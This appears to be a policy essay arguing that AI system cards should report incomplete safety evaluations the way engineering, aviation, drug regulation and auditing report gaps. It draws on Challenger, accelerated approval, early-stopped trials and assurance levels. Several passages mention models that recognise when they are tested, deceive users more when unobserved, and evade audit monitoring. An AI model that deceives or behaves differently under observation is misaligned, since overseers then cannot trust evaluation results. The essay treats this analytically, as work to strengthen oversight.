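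A penetration test report normally gives the dates of the test, the systems in scope and the ones the client excluded. It should also list constraints, such as the client forbidding attacks that could crash a live server or supplying a test account two days late. Testers commonly add that they may have missed weaknesses and that the findings describe the system only as it was during the test.

AI red teaming can adopt this format with little change, because readers can understand dates, scope and constraints even without a standard method. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 already includes most of these details. AI reports especially need them because people use the term "red teaming" loosely. NIST notes that some common uses in AI conflict with each other and with usage in other fields.

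The format works less well for readers who had no part in arranging the test. A company that buys five days of penetration testing knows what it paid for and can judge whether five days was reasonable for its network. Someone who reads in a system card that red teaming lasted five days lacks the background to make that judgment. The purpose of the test can also differ. A client mainly wants a list of vulnerabilities to fix, which is useful even if incomplete, whereas a developer may want to cite a lack of findings as evidence that a model is safe.

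### The engineer's own duty

The rules above apply to organisations, but the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) also places a duty on the individual who writes the report. Section II.3.a of its code, as quoted in NSPE's *Duty to Report* (2022), requires engineers to be objective and truthful in professional reports and to include "all relevant and pertinent information". Reports should also carry a date showing when the information was current. Section III.3.a forbids statements that misrepresent or omit a material fact.

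NSPE's ethics board applies the code to particular cases. In *Incomplete Plans and Specifications*, "Engineer A" submitted final drawings and specifications for a project although he knew much of the information was missing. He was confident that federal funds would cover any extra costs. "Engineer B" approved the drawings for the federal government. The contractor who won the job later called the project "unbuildable" without major changes.

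The board found Engineer A's explanation unconvincing, according to the reprint in EZ-PDH's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*. The client had chosen him for his expertise, presumably including the ability to do all the work in the time available. The board wrote that his comment about federal funds bordered on fraud. It was also troubled by Engineer B's approval, though it didn't know all the circumstances. If Engineer B couldn't review the drawings properly, he should have told a supervisor, who could have assigned someone else.

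Both parts of this reasoning apply to AI. An evaluator who accepts a deadline takes on some responsibility for finishing the work or reporting that it is unfinished. A reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to check a capability report should say so instead of signing it. The date requirement would also help with results that a developer calls preliminary and never updates.

An incomplete AI evaluation is harder to recognize than an incomplete set of drawings. A contractor can't build from drawings that lack essential dimensions, so someone eventually notices the gap. A set of evaluations has no comparable point of completion, and users can run the model whether or not anyone tested it well. An evaluator who wants to follow the code therefore needs something like the reasonable-reader test. Many AI evaluators also don't belong to a profession with such a code, so they have less support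 if a manager asks them to drop a caveat.

### Challenger

Good records achieve little if decision-makers never see them. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the two rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had originally expected hot gas to touch the rings. When rings came back from flights partly burnt, both organisations increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

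On a flight in April 1985, a primary O-ring in one booster's nozzle joint never sealed, and the backup ring was damaged too. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, imposed a launch constraint, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. By NASA's definition, a constraint remained in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

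Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint meant NASA had "to address the observations". Rogers asked, "Do you mean think about it?" Mulloy replied that it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was within NASA's experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. This was much weaker than the written definition, which required reasons to believe the damage would not happen again. Mulloy was willing to fly with damage that resembled what NASA had already seen and analysed.

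The senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In December 1985 Thiokol had asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though engineers were still working on a solution. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, said he had proposed this "because I was asked to do it". NASA's engineering director wanted to clear problems that had been open for a long time. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch.

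As a result, the constraint did not come up in the final readiness reviews. The Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in Thiokol's signed certificate of flight readiness, or anywhere else in the several inches of review paperwork. It concluded that the officials would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers were worried about the forecast, which was far below the 53°F of the coldest flight so far. Thiokol first advised against launching below that temperature, but its managers then reversed the advice despite the engineers' continued opposition. In the discussions, the managers looked at temperature only for the flights on which heat had affected the O-rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no obvious pattern. The Commission later printed a chart of these flights above a second chart that included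 the undamaged ones. Its figures for all flights were as follows:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with 15% of the warmer ones. In total, seven of the 24 flights had damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those seven was about 0.3% (35 of the 10,626 possible groups of four). The Commission chose the dividing line between cold and warm flights after seeing the data, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but the pattern deserved attention before a launch in much colder weather.

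The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that presenting all the data would probably have led to a different decision. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* reports his view but notes that it is unclear how much of the data anyone had collected in one place by then. The engineers had also reached the right conclusion without the full data, so the flights missing from their chart were only part of the problem.

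AI developers could make the same mistake by studying only the runs in which a model misbehaved. Suppose a model suspects a test in 900 of 1,000 conversations, and deceives its users in five of those 900 and five of the other 100. The deception rates are 0.6% and 5%, so ordinary testing greatly understates the danger. A developer who looked only at the ten deceptive conversations would see an even split and could conclude that suspicion makes no difference. Readers need the total number of conversations in each group, including those without deception.

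The waivers show the risk of repeated exceptions. A developer may have a good reason to skip expert red teaming for one model, but a reader should be able to see whether it is the third model in a row to skip it. Repeated comparisons with earlier models carry a similar risk, because each new model can look acceptable by comparison while the overall danger grows. Anthropic raised its alignment-risk estimate in September 2026, which suggests that it does not simply reuse its earlier conclusions.

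NASA at least had a fixed standard, since hot gas was never supposed to reach the O-rings. AI developers often replace their tests when models become too capable for them, as Anthropic had to do with several of its own. Unless developers run both the old and new tests on at least one model, nobody can tell whether a reassuring result reflects a safer model or an easier test.

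## Approval on incomplete evidence in aviation and medicine

Repeated waivers let NASA keep flying the shuttle while its O-ring problem remained unsolved. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also lets some aircraft fly before testing is complete, but that permission expires on a fixed date. American drug law has comparable schemes. In all of them, a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough for now, and the law requires a warning that the evidence is incomplete.

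### Provisional aircraft certificates

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of an aircraft design. A manufacturer that has applied for one can get a provisional certificate in the meantime under part 21 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR). The FAA must find that nothing about the aircraft would make it unsafe within set operating limits. The manufacturer must certify that the design follows the airworthiness rules and that the aircraft "substantially" meets the requirements for how it flies, whereas a full certificate requires complete compliance.

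| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Not limited to one category | Transport category, which includes airliners |
| Flight hours on a prototype | 50 | 100 |
| Valid for | 24 months | 12 months |
| Further conditions for a US manufacturer | None of those listed for Class II | A certificate for another aircraft in the category, official flight tests in progress, a provisional flight manual |

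The rules are stricter for the aircraft that would carry the most people. These aircraft must fly longer before they get provisional approval, and their manufacturers then have half as much time to finish certification.

If an aircraft manufacturer has not yet established a limit, for example on weight or speed, it has to set an operating restriction instead. Similarly, an AI developer could release a model with desktop control switched off until it had tested that feature for misuse. This would protect users better than a caveat that the testing was incomplete.

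eCFR's *§ 91.317 Provisionally certificated civil aircraft* allows operators to use such aircraft for certification work, crew training, service testing, market surveys and demonstrations to possible buyers. They need special authorisation to use them for commercial air transport. Everyone on board must have a proper interest in the permitted activities or specific approval from both the manufacturer and the FAA, and the operator must tell each person that the aircraft is provisionally certificated.

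The eCFR's *Identification and Registration Marking* normally requires the operator of a provisionally certificated aircraft to display the word "provisional" near each entrance to the cabin or cockpit, in letters two to six inches high. People therefore see the warning before they board, whereas a reader of a system card may never reach a caveat on page 90.

Under eCFR's *§ 21.217 Duration*, the airworthiness certificates of individual aircraft end when the provisional type certificate ends. The FAA doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with the design, and the manufacturer bears the consequences if testing is late.

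### Accelerated approval of drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally wants evidence that a drug helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. It accepts an indirect measure, called a surrogate endpoint, only if that measure is well proven to predict such a benefit, as lower blood pressure predicts fewer strokes. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, a surrogate such as a shrinking tumour need only be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The scheme is for serious conditions that existing treatments don't address well enough.

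Surrogate measures can fail to predict whether a drug helps patients. The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance, gives the example of drugs that raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, without the expected benefit for the heart. So when the FDA approves a drug based on a surrogate, the main thing missing is proof that the drug helps. The FDA may also know less about rare or delayed side effects, because the trials are often smaller or shorter.

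AI developers also rely on surrogates, such as OpenAI's proxies for weapons risk. A drug company can later run a trial to check whether a surrogate predicted how patients fared, but AI evaluators can't do this for the worst outcomes. Even their trials with human participants stop well before anyone builds a weapon, so some proxies may never be confirmed.

#### The label

The FDA expects a drug's label to disclose the gap in evidence right beside the approved use. Its *Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2019) gives a model sentence: "This indication is approved under accelerated approval based on tumor response rate." The company should put this sentence immediately after the disease the drug treats, not under a separate heading, and include a similar statement in the label's opening summary. The company should generally add that continued approval may depend on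 a confirmatory trial.

According to the guidance, naming the surrogate endpoint may be enough to convey the uncertainty. Oncologists know that a tumour can shrink without the patient living longer, but many patients don't. For some drugs, the FDA suggests adding a sentence stating that no improvement in survival or symptoms has yet been established. Under the reasonable-reader test, every such label that a patient might read should include that sentence.

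If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the company removes or revises these statements and describes the new evidence. If the FDA withdraws approval for one use of a drug that stays on the market for others, the company must revise the label so that it no longer implies approval for that use. It may also have to add a warning, since some doctors will keep prescribing the drug for the withdrawn use.

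#### The confirmatory trial

By the date of approval, the FDA has to set conditions for the confirmatory trial, which may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company reports its progress about every 180 days, and the FDA has to publish what the company reports. The FDA can use a fast procedure to withdraw approval if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the trial fails to confirm the benefit, other evidence fails to show that the drug is safe or effective, or the company distributes false or misleading promotional material. The procedure still includes notice, public comment, a chance to meet the commissioner or a deputy, and a written appeal.

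Several of these rules come from a reform that Congress passed in late 2022. Earlier that year, a government inspector found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials were behind their original schedule (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). Before the reform, companies reported on these trials only once a year. The reform also let the FDA require a trial to be under way before approval, which matters because patients have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor.

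Evaluators at an AI company may also find it harder to finish their tests after launch, when they have to work on the next model. A developer's promise to complete the missing tests would be more believable if it had already begun them.

The draft guidance excludes drugs for which a confirmatory trial would be infeasible. Similarly, a developer should call its results preliminary only if confirmatory testing is feasible. If nobody knows how to test a model that recognises when it is being tested, the developer shouldn't call its results preliminary, because more time alone won't make them final.

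Half of the accelerated approvals the FDA granted from 1992 to 2021 became full approvals, in a median of 3.2 years, though some of the rest were still awaiting results. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each. But three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned over the 2021 approval of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, and a congressional investigation raised the possibility that the FDA had used accelerated approval to get around weak evidence on patients' outcomes.

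Some of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed considered it a bad sign when a company turned to the scheme as a "salvage option" after failing to qualify for full approval. An AI developer could similarly misuse the word "preview" by applying it to a model that had failed the tests for a full release.

### Makena

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed. The FDA approved it in 2011 for women who had already had a premature baby, based mainly on one trial. In that trial, which Meis and colleagues published in 2003, about 36% of the women given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those given a placebo.

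The approval letter required a second trial, PROLONG, according to an FDA document on the withdrawal. PROLONG enrolled about 1,700 women and found almost no difference in births before 35 weeks, which occurred in 11.0% of the treated group and 11.5% of the placebo group.

The FDA proposed withdrawing approval of Makena in 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to MDedge's *FDA withdraws approval of Makena*. Craven (2023) notes in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* that the commissioner and the chief scientist withdrew approval in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal. The FDA announced that the decision took effect the same day and also covered the generic versions.

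The company had completed the required trial. The delay came afterwards, because a drug's approval stays in force until the FDA has made its case for ending it, whereas a provisional aircraft certificate would have expired long before then. Keeping the approval in force protects companies from hasty decisions, but it also meant that pregnant women kept receiving injections with no confirmed benefit.

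### Emergency use authorisation

In an emergency, the FDA can accept even weaker evidence. Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies once the health secretary has declared that circumstances justify emergency use. The FDA may then authorise an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available. The authorisation ends when the declaration does, unless the FDA revokes it sooner.

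The warning is a fact sheet, usually with one version for health workers and a plainer one for patients. As far as circumstances allow, recipients must be told that the FDA has authorised the product only for emergency use, what its significant benefits and risks are, how much about them is unknown, what the alternatives are, and that they can refuse it.

The first fact sheet for recipients of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, in December 2020, described the vaccine as unapproved and the duration of protection as unknown. The FDA had asked vaccine makers for a median of at least two months of follow-up, which was too short to determine how long protection would last. The agency approved the vaccine in August 2021, after longer follow-up.

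A system card is one long document that has to serve both a professional evaluator and someone choosing software for a bank. Writing two fact sheets avoids this problem, and a single page for the software buyer would leave little room to bury a caveat.

The law sets no general deadline for finishing the trials, although the FDA attaches conditions such as reporting serious side effects. The FDA can also revoke an authorisation quickly. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19 on 28 March 2020 and revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

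### Trials stopped early

Researchers sometimes end a clinical trial before it reaches its planned size because the drug already seems to work. An independent committee usually checks the data at intervals and can recommend stopping when withholding the drug from the control group would no longer be ethical. Under the 2010 edition of CONSORT, a checklist that many medical journals use for reports of randomised trials, researchers should explain any interim checks and the rules for stopping (item 7b) and state why the trial ended (item 14b).

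Readers need this information because repeated checks give researchers more chances to get a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers stop the trial as soon as a result passes the usual 5% significance threshold. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. Committees therefore require stronger evidence at early checks. This controls false positives, but a trial is still most likely to meet the threshold when chance has made the drug look better than it is.

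*The orthopaedic trauma literature* summarises a review by Montori and colleagues of 143 trials stopped early for benefit. On average, the trials had recruited 63% of the planned participants. The median reduction in risk was 47%, and trials with fewer outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, reported larger effects.

Researchers are also more likely to stop a trial early when a drug really works well, so a large effect doesn't by itself prove exaggeration. Bassler and colleagues (2010) therefore compared 91 truncated trials with 424 trials that had addressed the same 63 questions without stopping early for benefit. According to the study's protocol, *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the team planned to find the comparison trials through systematic reviews and check that participants, treatments and outcomes were similar.

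Relative risk is the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it. Dividing the relative risk in the truncated trials by the relative risk in the others for each question, then pooling the results, gave a ratio of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77).

A later paper by the same research programme, *Initiation and continuation of randomized trials after the publication of a trial*, describes this as an overestimate of about 30%, but the reported risk reduction can be inflated by more than that. If the other trials show a relative risk of 0.8, a 20% reduction, the truncated trials would be expected to show 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57, a 43% reduction. A drug with no effect would seem to reduce the risk by 29% in the truncated trials.

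The gap did not depend on whether a trial had a formal stopping rule, so following a rule and reporting it does not remove the exaggeration. Large gaps occurred in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials combined showed no significant benefit.

Statisticians objected that comparing stopped trials with completed ones exaggerates the bias. Suppose ten equally informative trials test a drug that reduces risk by 20%, and their results average 20%. Three show a 34% reduction and stop early, so the remaining seven average 14%. The stopped trials overstate the benefit by 14 points, but they appear to overstate it by 20 when compared with the other seven. Pooling all ten gives the correct figure of 20%. The objection is sound, but it doesn't much help a doctor who has only one of the stopped trials.

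How much to discount a trial that was stopped early depends partly on how common very effective drugs are. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million trials, assuming that 1% of drugs have an effect like that of the blood thinner warfarin. The rarer such drugs are, the more likely a very strong interim result is partly due to luck.

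An AI developer runs the same risk if it stops testing once a score looks acceptable. Suppose a model deceives users in 2% of conversations, and the developer wants a measured rate of 1% or less. If the developer commits to testing 1,000 conversations, the model has about a 1% chance of passing. If the developer also checks after the first 200 and stops if the rate is low enough, the chance is at least 24%, and each further check increases it.

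If a developer stops testing early because the deception rate has met its target, "We found deception in 1% of 200 conversations" would be accurate but misleading, because readers wouldn't know that the developer would have continued if the rate had been higher. In the spirit of CONSORT, the developer could write "We planned 1,000 conversations and stopped at 200 because the rate had met our target".

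The ethical case for ending a safety evaluation early is also weaker than it is for a drug trial, where stopping can spare the control group an inferior treatment. Ending an evaluation early mainly lets the developer launch sooner.

### AI models released as previews

AI developers sometimes call a release a "preview" or "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. No regulator grants these labels, unlike the "experimental" marking on an aircraft door, and the developer decides what they mean. A label could mean that safety evaluations are unfinished, that the service may be unreliable, or only that features may change. Unless the developer explains, users can't tell which evidence is missing or whether anyone is still collecting it.

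The FAA and the FDA also justify early use in ways that don't apply to many AI releases. The FAA keeps the number of people exposed small. The FDA accepts wider exposure when patients are seriously ill or there is an emergency, and existing treatments fall short. A preview open to the general public has neither justification if people could use a slightly weaker, fully tested model instead. Restricted previews are easier to defend. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release, which is closer to the FAA's approach, although the company imposed the restriction itself.

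Feedback from many users can reveal problems that tests miss, and service testing of a provisional aircraft has a similar purpose. But the people on board that aircraft know its status and have a reason to be there. Feedback is also a poor substitute for tests of dangerous capabilities, because someone who successfully misuses a model is unlikely to report it.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off the same day without a hearing, which the FDA could not do with Makena. The developer can't switch off an open-weight model, because users have their own copies, so calling such a release a preview offers little protection. Even with a hosted model, the developer loses revenue by switching it off, and the preview label doesn't give anyone else the power to make it do so.

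A developer could commit in advance to an expiry date, as is done in aviation. It could write, "This preview will end on 1 June unless we have published the remaining biology results by then." That is a stronger commitment than a publication date alone, because missing the deadline would mean withdrawing the product, not just leaving an outdated card online. The promise would still be voluntary, but any customer could check on 2 June whether the company had kept it.

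## Levels of assurance and limited opinions in auditing

An accountant who checks a company's figures has little freedom in describing the result, whereas an AI developer can call any release a "preview". Professional standards set one wording for a thorough check, another for a lighter one, and others for work the accountant could not do.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers independent checks of information other than past financial results, such as a company's emissions figures. A practitioner, usually an accountant, compares the information with stated criteria and reports to the people who will rely on it. The practitioner looks for material misstatements, meaning errors or omissions important enough to affect those readers' decisions.

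The standard defines two levels of assurance by the risk that the practitioner gives a clean conclusion on materially wrong information. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the risk may stay higher, but the work must still be likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential", so a quick look at the figures doesn't qualify.

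| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess the risks of material misstatement | Identify the areas where a material misstatement is likely |
| Company's own controls | Evaluate their design and check, by more than asking staff, that the company uses them | Consider how the company prepared the information |
| Gathering evidence | Respond to each assessed risk, and test the controls if the conclusion relies on them | Examine the areas identified |
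| If something looks wrong | Revise the risk assessment and change the plan | Do extra work until it is clear whether the information is materially wrong |
| Form of conclusion | Positive: "in our opinion" | Negative: "nothing has come to our attention" |

With reasonable assurance, the practitioner writes that, in their opinion, the company prepared its emissions report according to the criteria in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner reports only what they found. An article from ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body, gives the standard wording for a review of financial statements, which is that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statements are not fairly presented.

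AI developers often write "we found no evidence that the model can do X", which sounds like limited assurance, but they have not accepted the duties of a practitioner who gives it. A practitioner must follow up anything suspicious, so an evaluator who found a worrying transcript and had no time to investigate it could not honestly use the same wording. A practitioner must also be independent, summarise the work, and state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

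The practitioner also plans a limited assurance engagement from the start. A developer that planned fourteen days of biology tests and stopped after three has failed to get the evidence it set out to get. Under the standard, this is a scope limitation, which is treated separately from limited assurance.

The IAASB also bars practitioners from putting a serious reservation in a side paragraph. They may draw attention to an important matter under its own heading, but they have to make clear that it doesn't change the conclusion. If it does, they have to rewrite the conclusion. In the Opus 4.7 card, the admission of time pressure appeared on page 94 and the conclusion stayed the same. An auditor would have had to decide whether the missing work mattered, and then either change the conclusion or affirm it.

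#### Whether readers notice the difference

This wording helps only if readers can tell the two levels apart. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, which are indirect evidence here, explicit caveats had more effect than single hedging words. If people read assurance reports in the same way, they probably learn more from the sentence about "substantially lower" assurance than from the switch from "in our opinion" to "nothing has come to our attention".

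Readers of a system card could also notice that an outside firm had checked the model but miss how limited the check was, much as the participants overlooked the width of a range. The experiments did not involve investors reading assurance reports, who have more reason to learn the vocabulary, but a bank employee choosing an AI model is closer to a member of the public. ISCA's article also warns that a review may not suit complex businesses such as banks and insurers, because asking questions and analysing figures may leave too much risk. It suggests a full audit for them instead.

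### When auditors could not do the work

*ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, another IAASB standard, covers incomplete audits of financial statements. The text published by IRBA, South Africa's audit regulator, names three sources of a scope limitation: events outside the company's control, such as a fire that destroys its records; the nature or timing of the audit, such as the auditor being appointed too late to watch the annual stock count; and limits imposed by management, such as forbidding the auditor to attend the count. Missing a procedure does not count as a scope limitation if the auditor can get enough evidence in another way.

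If the evidence is still insufficient, the auditor considers what errors the missing work could have revealed and how much they would matter. The possible errors may be material but leave most of the accounts reliable, or they may be "pervasive". An effect is pervasive if it spreads beyond specific items, could involve a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish edition of the standard, still uses this definition.

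| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor knows the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor lacks the evidence to know | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

#### One stock count, five outcomes

Suppose a furniture retailer has assets of £100 million, including £60 million of stock, and an annual profit of £10 million. It appoints its auditor in January, too late to watch the stock count on 31 December. The auditor treats errors above £0.5 million as material, using 5% of profit as a rule of thumb.

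If the retailer's records are good, the auditor can count the stock in January, add back what the shops have sold since the year end and subtract new deliveries. This provides enough evidence for the auditor to give an ordinary, unmodified opinion.

If the records of one warehouse holding £2 million of stock are useless, the possible error is four times the material amount but only 2% of the assets. The auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for the possible effects" of the useless records. If those records covered a shop with £0.2 million of stock instead, the auditor would not need to qualify the opinion.

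If the records are useless everywhere, the auditor cannot verify 60% of the assets. The accounts may still be correct, but a qualified opinion would understate the problem, so the auditor disclaims an opinion, stating that there was not enough evidence to form one.

The last two outcomes arise when the records are good but show that the retailer has overstated its stock, and the retailer won't correct the figure. If the overstatement is £2 million, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, worded "except for the effects" rather than "except for the possible effects" because the auditor knows about the error. If it is £40 million, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, stating that the accounts are not fair.

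#### Wording that auditors may not use

IRBA's text rules out the phrases "subject to" and "with the foregoing explanation" in a qualified opinion because they are not clear or forceful enough. The auditor must also change the heading from "Opinion" to "Qualified Opinion", so even someone who reads only the headings will see that the opinion is qualified. The auditor gives the reasons under a separate heading, "Basis for Qualified Opinion".

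A disclaimer also changes how the auditor describes the work. The auditor may not write "we have audited" the accounts, only that the company engaged the auditor to audit them. Usually the report must also omit the section on key audit matters, because discussing other parts of the audit might make the accounts seem more credible than they are. This is stricter than the practice in AI, where Apollo Research declined to assess Opus 4.6 formally but the system card still reported Apollo's reassuring preliminary findings. Apollo's warning not to rely on those findings served much the same purpose as the auditing ban, while keeping them available to other researchers.

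#### Limits that management imposes

When management restricts the audit, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor informs the board and looks for other evidence. If the possible effects remain pervasive, the auditor withdraws if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. The restriction may also lead the auditor to reconsider the risk of fraud.

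A developer imposes a restriction of this kind when it chooses a launch date that leaves an external evaluator three days with a model. The evaluator could follow the same steps by asking for more time, telling the company's board and, if nothing changes, qualifying its conclusion or declining to give one. But an evaluator who withdraws may simply lose access to the next model, without causing the company the trouble with shareholders and regulators that an auditor's withdrawal can.

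#### Applying the rule to a system card

A developer can apply the same rule to its own evaluations by asking how far the effects of a gap could spread. If it tested a model for misuse in conversation but not on a desktop, the gap affects one use of the product. The summary could say, "Except for misuse through a desktop, which we did not test, we found no serious weakness in the safeguards." By the auditors' standard, the exception would have to appear in the summary itself, not only in a later chapter.

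Stopping the biology tests after three of fourteen days affects only one chapter, but biology may be a large part of the case that the model poses no catastrophic risk. A developer could give a qualified conclusion about the model as a whole if it named biology as the exception. It should give no conclusion about biology itself unless it had other evidence. A thorough test of a stronger model could provide that evidence, as the January count did for the retailer.

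A model that recognises when it is being tested is a wider problem because this could affect every result about its behaviour. If the developer can't show that the effect is small, the nearest audit equivalent is a disclaimer for all the behavioural results. Anthropic had some evidence of the size of the effect for Opus 4.7, so a qualified verdict might have been enough.

The comparison is weakest on materiality. The retailer's auditor could estimate the value of the stock at risk, but an evaluator can seldom say how much danger three missing days of red teaming might have revealed. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether a gap calls for a qualification or a disclaimer.

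### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs). It calls for independent experts with access to confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims and to say how far readers can rely on the findings.

| Level | Length | Main access | Example of a supported claim | What auditors could still miss |
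|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | "In three weeks we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks" | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, test logs, safety documents and interviews with staff | The auditors reproduced the company's capability evaluations, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
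| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

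At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. AAL-3 covers the whole company, but when the stakes are very high, the result still isn't reliable enough for a reader who suspects the company of exploiting every chance to cheat. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable enough for that reader, and might one day help countries verify an agreement on AI.

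Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more. The higher levels would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if substantial investment began soon.

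Even AAL-1 requires more than many outside testers get. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 were long enough for AAL-1, but the UK AI Security Institute's three working days with Opus 4.6 were not. If a system card described those three days as "below AAL-1", readers new to the field would have a standard to compare them with.

The example claim for AAL-1 includes the length of the test and, in the original wording, notes that auditors had only API access, meaning they could query the model but not look inside it. This is better than reporting only "we found no evidence". Readers would still need to know that three weeks is at the lower end of the scale, so the report should also print the level beside the claim.

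#### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

Much of the scale is designed to prevent what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which someone judges a company or system from one part of it. An auditor might examine the public model while the company runs a riskier version internally. The company might loosen a filter after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might carry it out in small steps once a scaffold gives it tools. Good security around the public service also does little to protect the model if a thief can copy it from a poorly guarded server.

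The paper notes that a favourable finding about one system may be true but still mislead people if they treat it as typical of the company. The finding therefore becomes a half-truth when a developer quotes it without stating its limits. An auditor can reduce this risk by naming the exact system in the conclusion, as testing laboratories do with the samples they test.

#### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Each finding would name the model version, its safety settings, how customers access it, and the changes that would require a new check. After any such change, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed it.

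Suppose auditors find that a model gives little help with biological weapons as long as a particular filter is running. If the developer relaxes the filter in June, the finding lapses then, even if the audit is only a month old. A fixed expiry date, like the one on a provisional aircraft certificate, might have left the finding in force for another year. A similar condition would have flagged the comparison in the Claude Opus 5 card when Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk in September 2026.

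One paper suggests checking governance once or twice a year, reviewing each release or serious incident as it happens, and monitoring the public service continuously. It acknowledges that there is no agreement on how large a change must be to trigger a new check. If every small update invalidated a finding, few findings would remain valid for a month, while a loose rule would leave outdated ones in force. Financial auditors have an advantage here because the accounts they audit describe a fixed date, which later changes cannot alter.

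Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, and they cite ISA 705 as a precedent. But under that standard, auditors who are denied access should qualify the opinion, disclaim it or withdraw, and they should give an adverse opinion only when they have evidence of errors. A refusal may make an auditor more suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the hidden tests went badly.

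### What outside testers get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three Access Levels (AL1 to AL3) to describe what an evaluator receives. The name is easily confused with assurance levels, but Access Levels measure the conditions of a test, not the confidence it justifies.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
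|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: queries, answers and written reasoning, with filters on or off, for several checkpoints and a helpful-only version | Grey-box: also further training on the evaluator's data and the probabilities behind each answer | White-box: also full access to the model's internal calculations |
| Information | Instructions given to the model, an outline of its training topics, details of safeguards and basic statements about internal results | Also detailed descriptions of the developer's evaluation methods | Also full internal reports, transcripts and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
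| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
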